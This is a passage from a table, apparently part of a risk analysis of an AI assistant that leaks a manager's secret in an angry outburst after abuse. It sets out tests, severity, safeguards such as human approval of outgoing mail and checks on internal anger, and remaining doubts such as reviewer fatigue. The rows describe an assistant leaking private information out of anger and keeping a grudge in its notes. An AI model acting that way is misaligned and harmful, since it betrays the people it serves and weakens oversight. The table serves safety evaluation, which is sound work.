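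| Test | Run 300 varied scenarios with an abusive manager and 300 matched ones with a polite manager. The assistant gains nothing from a leak in either set. Replace the secret with a lunch menu to check for plain errors, and change the assistant's personality to check for a copied role. |
| Severity | The outburst lasts minutes and involves no planning, unless the assistant saves a grudge in its notes. It affects one manager and her family, but other customers' copies may share the flaw. Nobody can make the secret private again. |
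| Safeguard | A person approves any message that sends private mail to new recipients. The company keeps combative traits out of the personality file. The developer trains the character on reasons for good conduct and on composure under insult, then checks internal signs of anger as well as tone. |
| Remaining doubt | The direct evidence for this route comes from strong artificial steering of one early version of Claude. Even if the assistant never leaks in the 300 abusive scenarios, the true rate could be about 1%. The person approving messages may stop reading them carefully. |
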